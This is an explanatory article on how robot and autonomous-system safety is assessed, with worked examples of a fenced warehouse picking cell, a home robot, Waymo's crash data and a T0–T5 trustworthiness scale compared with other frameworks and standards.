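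The warehouse could add carton taping later without training a new policy, but it would still need at least 299 more clean trials, a hazard analysis for the tape cutter, and tests of the seven new ways one task could follow another.

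## How is a narrow robot assessed for a limited set of conditions?

A narrow robot is easier to assess than a general one because its owner can fix most of the conditions in advance. Suppose the warehouse keeps its original shoebox policy and wants the arm to run overnight with nobody nearby to help. The assessment could follow the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the "robot application", meaning the arm plus its gripper, workpieces, program and surrounding machinery (ISO, 2025).

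Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a whole application for work near people, not the arm alone. An arm that is harmless when handling boxes of paper tissues may be dangerous when handling hot metal bolts.

### Fixing the conditions

The engineers first turn the operating domain into quantities they can measure. These limits are invented, like the other figures for this cell:

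| Condition | Limit | How the cell checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Box weight | 0.3 to 2 kg | Wrist sensor, compared with a scale under the bin |
| Box height, including the lid | At most 14 cm | Light beam across the conveyor that fills the bin |
| Light at the bin | 400 to 800 lux | Light sensor |
| Gripper speed | At most 1 metre per second | Safety controller |
| People | Nobody inside the fence while the arm can move | Switch on the gate |
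| Software | Policy release 12 | Version check at start-up |

No sensor could directly measure the original condition, that every box is closed, so a light beam checks for raised lids instead. A raised lid breaks the beam, and the conveyor diverts the box before it reaches the arm. An open box with its lid pressed flat would still get through, so the claim should state the height limit and the engineers should include some badly closed boxes in their tests.

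### Hazards and safety functions

Next, the engineers list what could hurt someone, including foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing in to fetch a fallen box. They try to remove each hazard by design, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings only for the risks that remain.

Design alone can deal with much of the danger from a thrown box. If the arm lets go of a box at speed v and height h, the farthest it can fly before landing is:

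d = (v / g) × √(v² + 2gh)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 1.5 metres, d is about 0.56 metres. If the fence stands a metre beyond the arm's reach and has a solid lower panel to stop sliding boxes, a thrown box stays inside. The policy may still throw boxes, but nobody is inside the fence to be hit. Boxes stay inside only while the safety controller enforces the speed limit.

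Other hazards need safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default grades for some of them:

| Hazard | Safety function | Default grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the gate while the arm is moving | Protective stop | PL d |
| A technician has to adjust the arm from inside the fence | Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second, and a hand-held switch that stops the arm when released | PL d for both |
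| Someone notices a danger that no sensor has detected | Emergency stop | PL c |

The emergency stop has the lowest grade of the four functions, probably because it is a backup that works only if somebody presses it. The cell also needs protection against restarting while a person is inside. The reset button should be outside the fence, at a spot where the operator can see the whole cell.

The previous edition required PL d for safety functions in general. Designers may now depart from a default grade if they do a fuller risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the list of defaults informative, but ISO's table of contents marks the annex containing it as normative, which makes it part of the requirements.

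The gate's protective stop depends on three parts, so the engineers add their failure rates. If the switch has 0.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the safety controller 0.3 and the arm 1.8, the total is 2.6. PL d allows between 1 and 10 such failures over the same period. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the new edition also accepts SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43, which this stop would meet. As well as having a low failure rate, the usual design for PL d has to keep working after any single fault.

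### Testing the cell

To validate the stop, the engineers open the gate while the arm is moving at full speed and full reach with a 2 kg box. If the arm again takes 0.3 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to stop, an approaching person walks 1.28 metres in that time. An outstretched hand could add 0.85 metres, so the gate has to be at least 2.13 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. A gate 2.3 metres away meets this requirement with a margin of 17 centimetres.

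They also check the settings, because a correct safety function can still stop the arm too late if someone has entered the wrong payload or tool. To test the restart protection, one engineer can stand in the least visible corner while another tries to start the arm.

The engineers then test the whole task. The 2,995 undamaged picks described earlier would support a damage rate of at most 0.1%, provided the boxes resemble those in normal use. They should run extra trials at the edges of the domain, with the heaviest boxes and dimmest light permitted, because these conditions may be rare in an ordinary shift.

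Overnight work also needs fault trials. If the arm reaches an acceptable state in 59 out of 59 network failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that it does so more than 95% of the time. Running 59 trials for each of six kinds of fault would take 354 trials, or about 12 hours at two minutes each. This level of assurance may be too low for a fault that could injure someone, but here the fence and the stop protect people even if the arm handles the fault badly.

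### Setting limits and ending the approval

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each field's rules also state when a robot must be reassessed or suspended. For this cell, the approval could allow overnight work under the conditions in the first table. After three dropped boxes, the arm would stop until morning, so that boxes don't pile up on the floor. The approval would lapse if:

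- the arm's braking time exceeds 0.6 seconds, which would use up almost all of the 17 centimetres
- the wrist sensor and the bin scale differ by more than 0.1 kg
- someone bypasses the gate switch
- anyone changes the policy, gripper, firmware or layout without a review
- the arm damages more than ten boxes in an eight-hour shift
- a year passes without new braking tests.

The damage limit has to allow for chance. At 600 picks an hour and a damage rate of 0.1%, the arm damages 4.8 boxes per shift on average, and it would damage more than ten in only about 1% of shifts. If the rate tripled, it would damage more than ten in about 85% of shifts, so staff would probably find out within a day.

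In the EU, manufacturers that follow the 2025 standard have been legally presumed since 7 September 2026 to meet the safety requirements it covers. Those requirements don't include packing shoes reliably, so the warehouse still needs the handling tests.

### AI outside or inside the safety function

The learned policy in this cell has no part in protecting people. In an open aisle, the warehouse might want a neural network to recognise people and stop the arm, and then the AI would be inside the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, covers both arrangements and sorts them into usage levels:

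| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network recognises a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions for it | A network looks for signs of wear in a scanner's signal |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | An AI tool generates the rules for when to stop |
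| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A policy often pushes the arm against its speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and fully separated from it | A policy cannot affect the gate's stop |

The report combines these levels with three technology classes. Existing safety standards can fully cover Class I. Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II, which needs extra methods, or Class III, for which no known methods were sufficient in 2024. At level D, engineers can use the existing standards whatever the class, even if the AI keeps learning during operation. At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only AI that finished learning before use, and it offers no accepted route for Class III.

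One policy can be at different levels for different safety functions. The policy does not affect how often people open the gate, so it can be at level D for the stop triggered by opening the gate. But if it keeps requesting movements above one metre per second, it puts more demand on the speed limit, so it is at level C for that function. Ordinary software that trims the requests first would reduce that demand and help the engineers argue for level D.

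A PL is easy to misread for a network that recognises people, because the failure rates added up for the gate describe parts breaking down. A network can overlook a crouching person while every part works. If people enter the aisle 20 times a day and the network misses one in 1,000, it would miss someone every 50 days on average, or every 1,200 hours. To match PL d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, it could miss at most one person in about 830,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 2.5 million entries without a miss.

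A buyer should therefore read a certificate for an AI-based person detector as applying only to the functions and conditions it names. It might cover only the electronics and the stop signal, or also detection at a stated distance, in stated lighting, of people who are standing, crouching or partly hidden. The certificate should also name the software version, because retraining the network could change which people the detector misses.

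The 2024 report mainly offers guidance, so ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements. Until an assessor can apply such requirements, relying on the fence for safety is much easier to justify than relying on the neural network.

### Driverless taxis, measured by the mile

Robotaxis can't have a fence, so the case for them depends much more on measured results. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US insurers' road-safety institute. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. These are its crash rates per million miles:

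| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file with the US regulator, regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police reports in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

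The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be as low as about 85%, which would still be large.

The independent study by IIHS supports the overall result. Its researchers used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of those crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

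Driverless cars are often empty, so some of Waymo's lower injury rate may come from having fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found an injury in 28% of the driverless crashes studied, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone inside, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But the study compares only crashes that happened, so this doesn't mean that empty seats account for 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag deployment rate is also lower, by 82%.

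Crash types partly explain the results. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where its advantage was only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Jang studied several companies' cars and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times for every time it ran into another vehicle. The driverless cars could still be partly responsible for being hit if they brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

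It also matters which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk or tired ones, but a city deciding whether to replace taxis might prefer a comparison with taxi drivers. Impact NYC has claimed that, relative to its size, Waymo's fleet has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) argues that the claim is wrong. Waymo says no public data would allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

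Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the US average used in the RAND study of self-driving cars, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected that Waymo was already claiming to save lives when it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that at that rate it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. The fleet has since grown a great deal, but Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles for the comparison.

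Waymo combines results from many software releases, which is a bigger problem for a claim about a limited set of conditions. The average is good evidence about the company's cars over several years, but a new release could be worse in some situations without changing the average much. The results also include help from remote workers, so they measure the whole service rather than the driving software alone.

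The operating domain has also been wider than what the crash comparison covers. Waymo (2026) stated in August that its intended domain in California included freeways, every speed limit, and all rain and fog, but not driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. The crash comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the roads and conditions also match.

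In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt because of the closed-lane problem.

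The freeway ban is consistent with the low injury rate on city streets. An assessor could accept a strong claim about injuries on city streets and still reject one about freeway construction zones. A single level for "Waymo" would hide that difference and the unresolved problem with school buses.

### Humanoids and homes

Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, is harder to bound. Earlier versions moved plastic containers in work areas that customers kept clear of people. A robot that falls in an empty area may break or drop its load, but it won't land on anyone, so the assessment doesn't have to establish whether its balance is reliable enough for work near people. Agility presents Digit 5 as able to work close to people, so its assessment does have to establish this.

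An assessor can apply parts of ISO 10218, such as the rules for gates and restarts, to a humanoid's work cell. But those rules don't cover walking or balance, and ISO 25785-1, which is meant to cover them, is still a draft. A certificate for a humanoid's battery or emergency-stop electronics would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the robot can stop safely beside a person.

ISO 10218 does not cover homes, because it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry them. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely.

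A warehouse can fix many of the conditions in a robot's cell. Suppose ten features of a room, such as the light, the clutter and who is present, can each take three forms. That gives 59,049 combinations, but if the warehouse fixes eight of the features, only nine combinations are left to test. Even a good standard can't fix the conditions in a home this way, because a family won't keep the furniture on marked lines or shut the children out whenever the robot moves.

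The fallback is also harder in the home of someone who is frail. A T3 robot may call a person for help, but the frail person may be the only one there, and may be unable to help if the robot has just dropped something on them.

### Can a narrow system reach T4?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a narrowly capable industrial system may support a T4 claim in a tightly constrained and extensively tested domain. The overnight picking cell is a good test case. Its fence and protective stop work without the policy. If the fault trials succeed, the arm can also handle a defined set of failures alone, choosing whether to set the box down, retreat or stop. It checks its own work and recovers from specified problems, as T3 requires.

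However, the T4 criteria also include "multiple tasks or skill combinations", and this arm has one task. The paper's T1 example, a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace, also sounds very much like the kind of narrow system that the paper says may reach T4.

If the levels are read literally, a machine that repeats one fixed movement could never leave T1, even with perfect fault handling and 20 years of records, because T2 extends the claim beyond predefined behaviour and each level includes the requirements of those below it. A more versatile arm with weaker evidence could be ranked above the fixed-movement machine.

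This happens because the scale measures both how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how much the claim covers. The paper describes the levels as expressing both "strength and scope", but it gives no rule for a claim that is very strong and very narrow.

Read most charitably, the examples illustrate typical cases and don't set limits. A guarded sequence belongs at T1 while a person has to watch it and handle anything abnormal. It could move to a higher level once the machine can handle the defined failures itself and its owner has evidence of this. On this reading, the levels mainly reflect how much people may leave to the machine, so the fixed-routine arm compared with AgiBot's stages could also support T4.

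The picking cell requires a less generous reading than that. Its policy chooses a different grasp and path for each box, so its behaviour isn't predefined. It also combines picking, checking, setting down and retreating, which can reasonably count as "skill combinations" within one task. An assessor could therefore give it T4 without interpreting the text very loosely, provided that the tests succeed and the warehouse accepts the remaining risk.

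For the machine with one fixed movement, the assessment would be clearer if the bounded claim stated the breadth and the level showed only how strongly the claim is supported. A buyer would then see "T4, for this one movement in this cell" and wouldn't mistake the machine for a versatile robot. But this would change the definitions of T2 and T4, so an assessor using this approach should say so beside the level.

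## Would two assessors give the same robot the same level?

Two careful assessors could give the same robot different levels, because the T0 to T5 scale leaves them a lot to decide. Two hypothetical robots show which of those decisions matter most.

The home robot has wheels and two arms. It runs on a general model, but its supplier permits only three tasks: fetching objects, picking up clothes and loading the dishwasher. When the robot gets stuck, it stops and calls a remote helper, who answers within 40 seconds. The supplier installs a new model every two weeks but last ran the safety tests three months ago.

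The other robot is the fenced picking cell, which does one task and runs software frozen at policy release 12. Its engineers have finished the trials for four of the six faults on their list, and an attendant stays nearby for now.

| Dimension | Home robot | Supports | Picking cell | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability adequacy | Finishes 90% of permitted tasks but often misses its own mistakes | T2 | Damages at most 0.1% of boxes and checks its own work | T4 |
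| Safety and residual risk | Has fixed limits on speed and force, but handles glasses and knives near people | T2 | Fence and gate stop protect people from the arm | T4 |
| System assurance | Stops after known faults, then needs the helper | T2 | Can set the box down, retreat or stop without the model or network | T4 |
| Evidence sufficiency | 408 trials of each task without a violation, all on the old release | T2, for that release | Clean trials for four of six faults | T3 |
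| Deployment governance | Supplier installs updates without new tests | T0 | Frozen software, a version check and written conditions for suspension | T4 |
| **Overall level** | | **T0** | | **T3** |

The home robot's 1,224 clean trials don't justify a level above T0, because they tested a model that is no longer in the robot. The limits on speed and force still work, since they don't depend on the model. However, even T1 requires a largely predefined routine and constant supervision, and the owners often leave the robot alone.

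The easiest improvement is to reinstall the tested release and keep it, which would immediately raise the home robot to T2. If the supplier wants to keep updating, it can repeat the trials for each new release. Ten test robots would need a little over eight hours to complete them at four minutes per trial, plus the time to reset the rooms.

The picking cell could reach T4 without the robot getting any better at its job. It needs 59 clean trials for each of the two remaining faults, which is about four hours of work at two minutes per trial, and an assessor who accepts that one task can qualify.

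### Where a second assessor might disagree

At T4 a robot must handle "a defined set of foreseeable failures" without immediate help, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* doesn't explain how to decide which failures belong in the set. Suppose a shoebox bursts about twice a year and spills tissue paper over the bin. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether this calls for more testing. A strict one might say that anything staff have already seen is foreseeable, so the cell needs another set of trials. A more lenient one might reply that the arm would fail to grip the paper, stop after three attempts and do no harm, which the existing tests already cover.

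They could also disagree about how many trials are enough:

| What the assessor wants to show, with 95% confidence | Clean trials per fault | Time for six faults |
|---|---|---|
| Each response works more than 95% of the time | 59 | 12 hours |
| All six responses work more than 95% of the time | 94 | 19 hours |
| Each response works more than 99% of the time | 299 | 60 hours |

With 59 clean trials per fault, an assessor who uses the first row would give the cell T4, while one who uses either of the other rows would give it T3. The right choice of row depends on how much harm a failed response could do.

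For the home robot, assessors have to decide what counts as one task. Loading a dishwasher could be a single task, or loading plates, glasses and knives could each be a separate task. If one trial in 20 involved a knife, the 408 dishwasher trials include only about 20 with knives. Twenty trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%. An assessor who treats knives separately would therefore find little support for letting the robot handle them, even after the supplier restores the tested release. The supplier could exclude knives from the claim, but then the robot would have to recognise them and leave them on the counter.

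Two assessors can give a robot the same level for different reasons. One might blame the home robot's T0 on poor governance, because nobody tested the updates, and another on missing evidence, because the current release has no test results.

### How one disagreement changes the level

Suppose the engineers finish the remaining fault trials, and every dimension of the picking cell supports T4. The strict assessor still wants trials with burst boxes, so marks evidence as T3. The average across the five dimensions falls only from 4.0 to 3.8, but the ceiling rule lowers the overall level from T4 to T3. The warehouse may then have to pay a night attendant because of that one judgement.

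This is most likely to happen to robots without an obvious weakness. Imagine that a second assessor has a 10% chance of marking any one dimension a level lower, independently of the others. If all five dimensions start at T4, the chance that the overall level falls is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one dimension is at T3 and the others are at T4, the result changes only if the T3 dimension gets a lower mark, so the chance of a change is 10%.

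The ceiling rule also turns most random errors into lower levels. To raise the cell above T4, the second assessor would have to mark all five dimensions up, which would happen once in 100,000 assessments if they were as likely to mark a dimension up as down. Erring downwards is sensible when people could get hurt, but it can also mean paying for unnecessary tests or attendants.

An average would still be worse, since it would give the home robot 1.6 despite its untested updates. The assessors should publish all five results with their reasons, so the warehouse can see that they disagree only about burst boxes.

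### Objections to the scale

Nobody appears to have published an application, trial or critique of the scale between its release in July 2026 and early December. The objections here therefore come from the scale's wording and from working through the two examples.

The levels have no numerical thresholds, so one company's T3 may rest on 59 trials and another's on 299. Leaving the numbers to standards for each field makes sense, because a robot that carries patients can't have the same limit on drops as one that carries shoeboxes. Until those standards exist, a level means little unless the assessor reports the thresholds with it.

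Such thresholds can be written. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing and certification company, describes an audit catalogue it has been developing for machine-learning systems since 2019. The auditors define the application domain statistically, set minimum performance according to risk and test the system on independently sampled data.

A single number also loses information. A T2 robot might be clumsy but well guarded, or skilful but poorly monitored. A buyer could perhaps add monitors to the skilful robot, but could do little about the clumsy one. Publishing the five results, with the overall level as a summary, solves most of this problem.

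Companies also have a reason to define the operating domain narrowly. The home robot's supplier might get a T3 claim, without changing the robot, by limiting the claim to loading dry plates in an empty kitchen. That would be honest if software refused every other job, but advertising it as a "T3 home robot" would be misleading if only 5% of owners' requests fit the description. Suppliers should have to publish the share of real requests that the claim covers, which the scale doesn't currently require.

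Self-grading is a more serious problem, because a company can award its own robot T4 until its field has rules for independent assessment. Outside assessors don't fully solve this if the company can choose among them. If each assessor independently has a 59% chance of giving a robot T4, a company that hires three and publishes only the best result will get T4 93% of the time. Companies should register each assessment before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. Tests on samples that the developer has never seen, as in TÜV AUSTRIA's method, would also help.

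Nobody has tested the scale in a trial, which isn't surprising because it is only four months old. The examples here show how two trained assessors could disagree, but no one knows whether they would agree on nine robots in ten or only five.

### Grading each quality separately

Other frameworks don't produce a single level, which avoids the problems of having one. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 papers and standards and sorts the qualities found in them into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability (how easily others can check and understand the system) and ethics.

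Their assessment has six stages:

1. Regulators, developers, users and others with a stake in the system choose the qualities that matter and rate the risk of each.
2. Assessors find a standard and a measurement for each quality, or agree on one if none exists.
3. They test each quality, using several independent methods where the risk is high.
4. They compare the evidence with the risk and with any minimum requirement.
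5. They display the results.
6. Qualities that pass may go on to monitoring during use. Those that fail go back to the developers for changes and another assessment.

For the home robot, the group would probably rate security as high risk, because the robot carries cameras around people's bedrooms. A software review alone would not be enough, so the assessors might also hire someone to try to hack the robot. If the two methods covered different parts of the system, they wouldn't confirm each other, and the result would count as evidence from one method, which is only enough for a lower-risk use.

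The result is a pass or fail for each quality, plus a chart that compares each score with its minimum. In the paper's made-up example, a swarm of robots does well on task performance but spends too much time idle. An assessor could see from the chart that using fewer robots might help, which a single level would not show.

However, Chance and colleagues also propose a simple star rating for people such as purchasing managers, based largely on how many different methods support the result. This single grade would lose some of the same information.

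### Adapting the qualities to the user

In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues start from the idea that different people need to know different things. The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the research centre FZI, divides trustworthiness into ability and assessability. Ability covers validity (whether the system does what it is meant to), reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is how well people can judge that ability, and it covers transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability.

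An assessor adapts this list in four steps: study the application and the people involved, choose the relevant characteristics, pick a measurement for each, and define levels for each. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its users mostly care whether it cleans the floor, gets stuck or leaks pictures of their home, so the team removes safety, security and accountability from the users' list and adds privacy. A certification agency would still need the three removed characteristics.

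The levels have numerical thresholds. For validity, the paper suggests coverage of more than 80% for L1, 90% for L2, 95% for L3 and 98% for L4. A vacuum cleaner that reaches 96% of the floor would get L3 for validity, whatever its level for privacy, so buyers can compare two products one characteristic at a time.

Leaving safety off the users' list is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, since most people assume it can't hurt them. Leaving it off would be a mistake for a home robot that carries knives, because the owners decide whether to leave the robot alone with a child. The framework also has no rule for combining the characteristics, so it doesn't give the owners an answer. Máté and colleagues say their model still needs empirical validation, and they plan case studies in higher-risk fields.

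### Building trustworthiness into development

The German rule series VDE-AR-E 2842-61, published by the electrical engineering association VDE, is mainly a guide to developing a trustworthy system, not a scale for grading a finished one. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) covers the development work in which engineers treat the robot, its users and its surroundings as one "solution". Another part of the series, also valid since July 2025, covers hardware, software and AI, and the checks needed before and after release.

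The series is sometimes associated with a "trustworthiness performance level" (TPL), which sounds much like a T level. The term appears in Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a 2020 white paper from the Bavarian research institute fortiss that inspired the series. The paper defines a TPL as a one-dimensional performance attribute of a trustworthiness requirement, so a robot could have dozens of TPLs, one for each requirement, and none would grade the whole robot.

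For the home robot, engineers might identify the hazard that it drops a knife on someone's foot. They would then write a requirement that its vision system must recognise knives, and attach a TPL that expresses how demanding the requirement is. The developers would follow an "AI blueprint", a template for building one kind of AI, with steps for preparing data, designing and training the network, and testing it. They would deliver the vision system with an uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI), which expresses how much trustworthiness they achieved.

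The final product, an assurance case, is the most useful of the three results for an engineer who needs to know what a new camera might affect. But Putzer and Wozniak leave the detailed definition of the confidence measure to later work, so two assessors with only the white paper could disagree about whether a UCI is high enough.

The series is also hard to use. Johner Institute's *Why VDE-AR-E 2842-61 trustworthy AI systems doesn't just apply to development*, written around 2021 with Putzer's help, recommends the series but describes parts of it as academic and imprecise. VDE had by then postponed the application guide.

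The results for the home robot could look like this, again with invented entries:

| Framework | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 to T5 | One level for a bounded claim | T0 until someone tests the current release |
| Chance and colleagues | A pass or fail for each quality, with a chart | Passes usability, fails security |
| Máté and colleagues | A separate level for each characteristic, chosen for a particular group | For owners: validity L2, privacy L1 |
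| VDE series and white paper | An assurance case, with a TPL for each requirement and a UCI for each AI component | Knife recognition falls short of its requirement |

All four frameworks still require judgement. Chance and colleagues let the interested parties choose the qualities, and a different group might choose different ones. Máté and colleagues expect users and certifiers to produce different lists. The T scale is the most useful of the four for deciding how much supervision a robot needs, but an engineer who wants to improve the robot would learn more from any of the others.

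### What a domain profile would settle

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that each field write a profile, a document that turns the general levels into specific requirements. It lists six things that a profile should define. For T4 picking cells, they might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| Task and operating domain | Closed boxes of up to 2 kg in a fenced cell. Picking, checking and setting down count as a combination of skills |
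| Capability and safety thresholds | At most 0.1% of boxes damaged, with 95% confidence |
| Safeguards and fallback | A gate stop rated PL d, and a way to set the box down without the model or network |
| Test scenarios and strength of evidence | 94 clean trials of each of six named faults, with an outside laboratory choosing the boxes |
| Monitoring, intervention and incident reports | Report any box that leaves the cell within 24 hours |
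| Reassessment, downgrade, suspension and renewal | Retest after every new policy release, and renew each year |

This would settle all three disputes about the cell. The profile specifies whether one task is enough, how many trials the engineers need and which faults they have to test. If burst boxes aren't among the six, the strict assessor can ask for them to be added to the profile, but can't withhold one warehouse's level for that reason alone.

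The authors would have to make the same judgements, and any mistake could affect every warehouse. They should therefore include people who run these cells or work beside them, as well as the companies that sell them.

For fenced cells, the committee behind ISO 10218 would be a natural choice, since its standard already covers gates, stops and restarts. Homes are much further from having a profile. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social questions. The use of key safety standards in that research also lagged behind the technology. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that published the *White Paper on Embodied AI*, is looking for partners to develop standards for AI-enabled robots.

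### China's plan for humanoid standards

China has the most ambitious plan. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to a story carried by Xinhua (闫, 2026). The draft was open for comments from 25 August to 23 September. It covers testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance, and the ministry wants more than 200 companies to adopt the standards.

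Several of the proposals could supply parts of a profile. The draft includes requirements for robots in structured and semi-structured industrial settings, which would help define an operating domain. It also proposes a unique identifier for each robot, which could link the robot to its test results and incident reports. The proposed common method for grading what humanoids can do would be closer to AgiBot's stages than to the T levels.

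China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects and 85% of grasps of fragile or easily deformed ones. The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. One of the standards covers a simulated test platform with the same scenes and rules for every company, which should make results easier to compare.

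E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, told the newspaper that the figures are minimums. A 90% success rate is a reasonable minimum for capability, but at 600 picks an hour, an arm that only just met it would miss 60 boxes an hour. A threshold also needs a minimum number of trials. In only ten trials, a robot with a true success rate of 80% would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times and appearing to pass.

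According to E Lei, the drafters set the numbers through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. The Beijing centre also develops its own robots. Developers know what is technically possible, so it makes sense to involve them, but someone else should decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Whoever writes a profile can test it before publishing it. Suppose two teams grade the same 20 robots from the same files and agree on 14, or 70%. Some of that agreement could be luck, especially if both teams give most robots T2. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

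κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, κ is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The authors could then look at the six robots on which the teams disagreed, rewrite the unclear requirements and repeat the exercise with new teams and robots.
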